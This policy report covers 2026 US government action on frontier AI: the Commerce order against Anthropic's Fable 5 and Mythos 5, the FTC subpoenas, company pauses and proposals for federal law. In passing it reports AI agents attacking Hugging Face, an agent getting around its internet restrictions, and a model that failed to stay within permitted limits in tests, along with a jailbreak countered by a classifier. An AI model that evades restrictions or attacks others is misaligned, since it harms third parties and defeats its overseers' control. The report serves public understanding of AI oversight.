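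In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks", not a phone call. According to S&P Global, he would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the decision and were not required to.

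Four members of the House, two from each party, had already questioned that procedure. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether Commerce had followed the statute's process for consulting other agencies and notifying the public, and whether it had held every developer's models to the same standard. They also asked for the technical evaluations.

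Neither Amazon's report nor the government's own evaluation appears to be public, so outsiders can't check the finding of risk behind the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that the government had not published the order itself, although Bloomberg did so four days after Anthropic received it.

### How the suspension ended

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to certain American organisations. In his letter, he praised "significant progress" and mentioned the company's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he wrote that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", as *Trump administration lifts export bans on Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5* reports. Fable 5 returned the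 next day. S&P Global calls this a partial reversal, perhaps because Anthropic was still consulting officials about who else could have Mythos 5.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The company says the classifier stops the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help test them and computing power for research. The private letter thus gave officials much of what a testing law might have required of every developer.

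### Whether the government treated other models alike

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 during the same weeks. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had shown the model to officials and that Sam Altman discussed it with Lutnick two days before the launch. OpenAI then announced that, at the government's request, it would first release the model to a small group of trusted partners.

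| Model | What the government did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Binding order after release | Unavailable to everyone until 1 July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The same order | Some American organisations regained access from 26 June |
| GPT-5.6 | Request before release | Limited preview from 26 June |
| GPT-5.5 | No known restriction | Remained available |

The government restrained both companies' newest models, but only Anthropic faced a legal order and lost a product that customers were already using. OpenAI's early cooperation may explain some of the difference, but it can't explain all of it, because Anthropic says the US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. The treatment of GPT-5.5 is harder to justify if Anthropic's tests are accurate and officials were concerned about what the jailbreak had produced. If they feared what Fable 5 might do after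 a worse jailbreak, they had grounds to treat it differently from GPT-5.5.

Some observers suspected a grudge, because in February and March 2026 Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had labelled Anthropic a security risk to the supply chain, told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's evidence "slim". The judge ruled in August that the designation was unlawful and violated the company's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

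The ruling shows that a company can sometimes successfully challenge selective treatment in court. But it concerned a dispute over military use of Anthropic's models, and a different department sent the June letter. Commerce also withdrew its restrictions within three weeks, which would be odd if it had meant to punish the company. The government treated the companies differently, but the public evidence does not establish why.

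The June testing framework also became less voluntary. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow it. A developer has good reason to cooperate with an official who can switch off its main product in an evening, but it can't easily work out how to avoid a shutdown because the official has never published a standard.

### The Federal Trade Commission

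The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies in any industry for unfair or deceptive practices. One day after the White House accord, it confirmed that it was investigating AI developers (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). In mid-October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

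The FTC's demands run to more than 50 pages each. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that they cover safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and that the FTC plans to question senior executives under oath. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests hack someone. He also belongs to Trump's new AI task force, which Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes as more concerned with American leadership in the industry than with regulation.

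The inquiry could help enforce the accord indirectly. If a company falsely told customers it had kept its promises, the FTC could treat that as deception. But the agency generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice. It normally obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company later violates it. A company that openly dropped a promise would be harder to punish than one that lied about keeping it.

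### Why companies abandon pauses and ask for laws

Developers say competition makes voluntary restraint difficult. Suppose two equally advanced companies must each decide whether to pause for safety work. The table shows one company's profit under each combination of choices, using invented figures.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | $3 billion | $0 |
| Company continues | $4 billion | $1 billion |

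Whatever the rival does, the company earns $1 billion more by continuing. The rival reasons the same way, so both continue and earn $1 billion each, although each would have earned $3 billion if both had paused. Economists call this a collective-action problem. A law could solve it by imposing an expected penalty of more than $1 billion on any company that continued.

Anthropic's conduct fits this pattern. The company used to promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It removed the promise in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company can pause without losing its place only if it is far ahead.

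Yet companies do sometimes pause alone. In August OpenAI announced a two-week halt to some of its training after the Hugging Face attack, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. After another agent got around its internet restrictions on 20 September, the company paused other training and testing of its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted limits in internal tests, according to Reuters.

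These pauses show that the table omits the harm an accident can do to the company that causes it. A developer whose agents have just attacked somebody faces lawsuits and angry customers, so stopping may be in its own interest. But OpenAI chose when to stop and could choose when to start again, and its rivals had no duty to wait.

*AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the leaders of several AI developers called for government limits within hours of one another on 30 November 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed compulsory risk assessments and audits, embedded evaluators, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. He also suggested letting the government block training or releases. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wanted shared limits on how far AI could surpass human intelligence, and wanted developers to prove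 their safeguards before passing each limit. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep AI under human control.

### Sincerity and self-interest

Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large companies could absorb the fixed costs of such rules but that the makers of many small, customised models could not.

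His objection depends on which companies a law would cover. A $5 million audit would take 0.01 percent of a company's revenue if that revenue were $50 billion, but half if it were $10 million. A law that exempts small companies, as SB 53 largely does, avoids much of this problem. It also leaves out small models that anyone can download and alter, which some safety advocates consider dangerous.

Amodei's waiting period would be an odd way to gain an advantage, because it would most slow down the companies whose newest models do the most to speed up their research, and Anthropic is probably one of them. The company had also recently delayed training its next model by six weeks. Even in June, while protesting against the order on Fable 5, it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law. This is decent evidence that Amodei means what he says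 about regulation, though a leader can sincerely fear an accident and also like rules that keep newcomers out.

Protection from liability is a more plausible motive for some of OpenAI's proposals. A single federal law could spare it from separate state rules, and proof that it had met a federal standard might help it in court. OpenAI published its plan months before California sued, so the suit can't have prompted the plan, but it has given the company a stronger reason to want state power limited.

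### OpenAI's federal framework

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on 2 June, the same day as Trump's testing order, proposes making testing compulsory. Once CAISI had enough experts, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before release. Large developers would also hire an outside auditor every year, report serious incidents and protect unreleased weights from theft. Other assessors, certified by CAISI, would periodically examine internal use and progress towards AI that improves itself.

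CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. If it missed its deadline, even for lack of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. The deadline would prevent a slow agency from holding up a harmless model indefinitely, but it would also let Congress weaken the law by underfunding CAISI.

Amodei's proposal differs most on this point, since he would let the government refuse. Altman and Brockman's later memo also seems to go further than their company's plan, because having to prove safeguards before crossing a limit implies that somebody can reject the proof.

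The incident duty in OpenAI's plan covered only "deployed models", so it might not have covered incidents involving unreleased models in internal tests, possibly including the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI apparently recognised the gap, since its August proposal to California covered testing.

OpenAI also wants Congress to override state laws on the same frontier risks. It argues that states have tested the basic rules and that one national system would now give companies certainty, but it rejects "blanket safe harbors" from liability. Democrats in Congress generally want federal rules to be a minimum that states may exceed, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. Under their approach, California could still act if CAISI were short of money or a president told the agency to be lenient with a company.

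### The case against binding rules

Trump says AI is vital to American interests and has resisted calls to slow it down. His administration says that having fewer rules has led to rapid growth and investment in the industry. Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Officials can point out that an American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers, and that a detailed testing rule might be obsolete within a year.

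These are good reasons to keep a law short and easy to revise, but weaker reasons to have no law, because the administration has itself restricted AI models when it thought them dangerous. The June order gave Anthropic no notice and disrupted customers worldwide. With a published rule, companies would at least have known what to fix before they released a model.

The libertarian Cato Institute also opposes heavy regulation, but it worries about the president's discretion too. Cato's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* argues that any power to shut down a model needs a clear threshold and that the government should have to defend its decision before a judge. It cites a draft bill from Anthropic that uses the same threshold of deaths, injuries and damage as SB 53.

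Such a threshold would make it harder to punish a company for its politics. Officials could easily apply it after a disaster, but before a release they would still have to predict whether a model could cause one. The jailbreak that Anthropic described would probably not have met the threshold.

### Congress after the midterm elections

Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In an exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, though the question did not separate AI from data centres.

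Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over at least four Republicans. Trump could then veto the bill. To override him, Democrats would need 11 more votes than they have in the Senate and up to 31 more in the House, if every member voted.

Democrats will find it easier to investigate. From January 2027, Democratic committee chairs can issue subpoenas, which they could use to demand the evaluation behind the Fable 5 order. Jones Walker expects hearings on the voluntary testing of models before release. House Democrats have already asked five developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours, though compliance is voluntary for now.

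Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to lead the Commerce Committee, wants enforceable federal safety standards, independent audits before release and compulsory incident reports. Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a bill that would make developers liable when an AI system causes harm by doing something that would be unlawful if a person did it. Other Democrats favour a federal charter like a bank's. Democratic leaders haven't settled which committees should handle AI, and some incoming chairs oppose a special panel on it because it would take work away from their committees.

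A bill with Republican support has a better chance. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* describes talks in September between the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republican senators Ted Cruz and John Thune on a safety bill. Supporters could also attach AI rules to a defence or spending bill that Trump would be reluctant to veto. Crowell & Moring thinks Congress may tighten controls on chip exports before the new members take their seats. Those controls would restrict who can buy the hardware, but American developers would still have no general federal safety law to follow.
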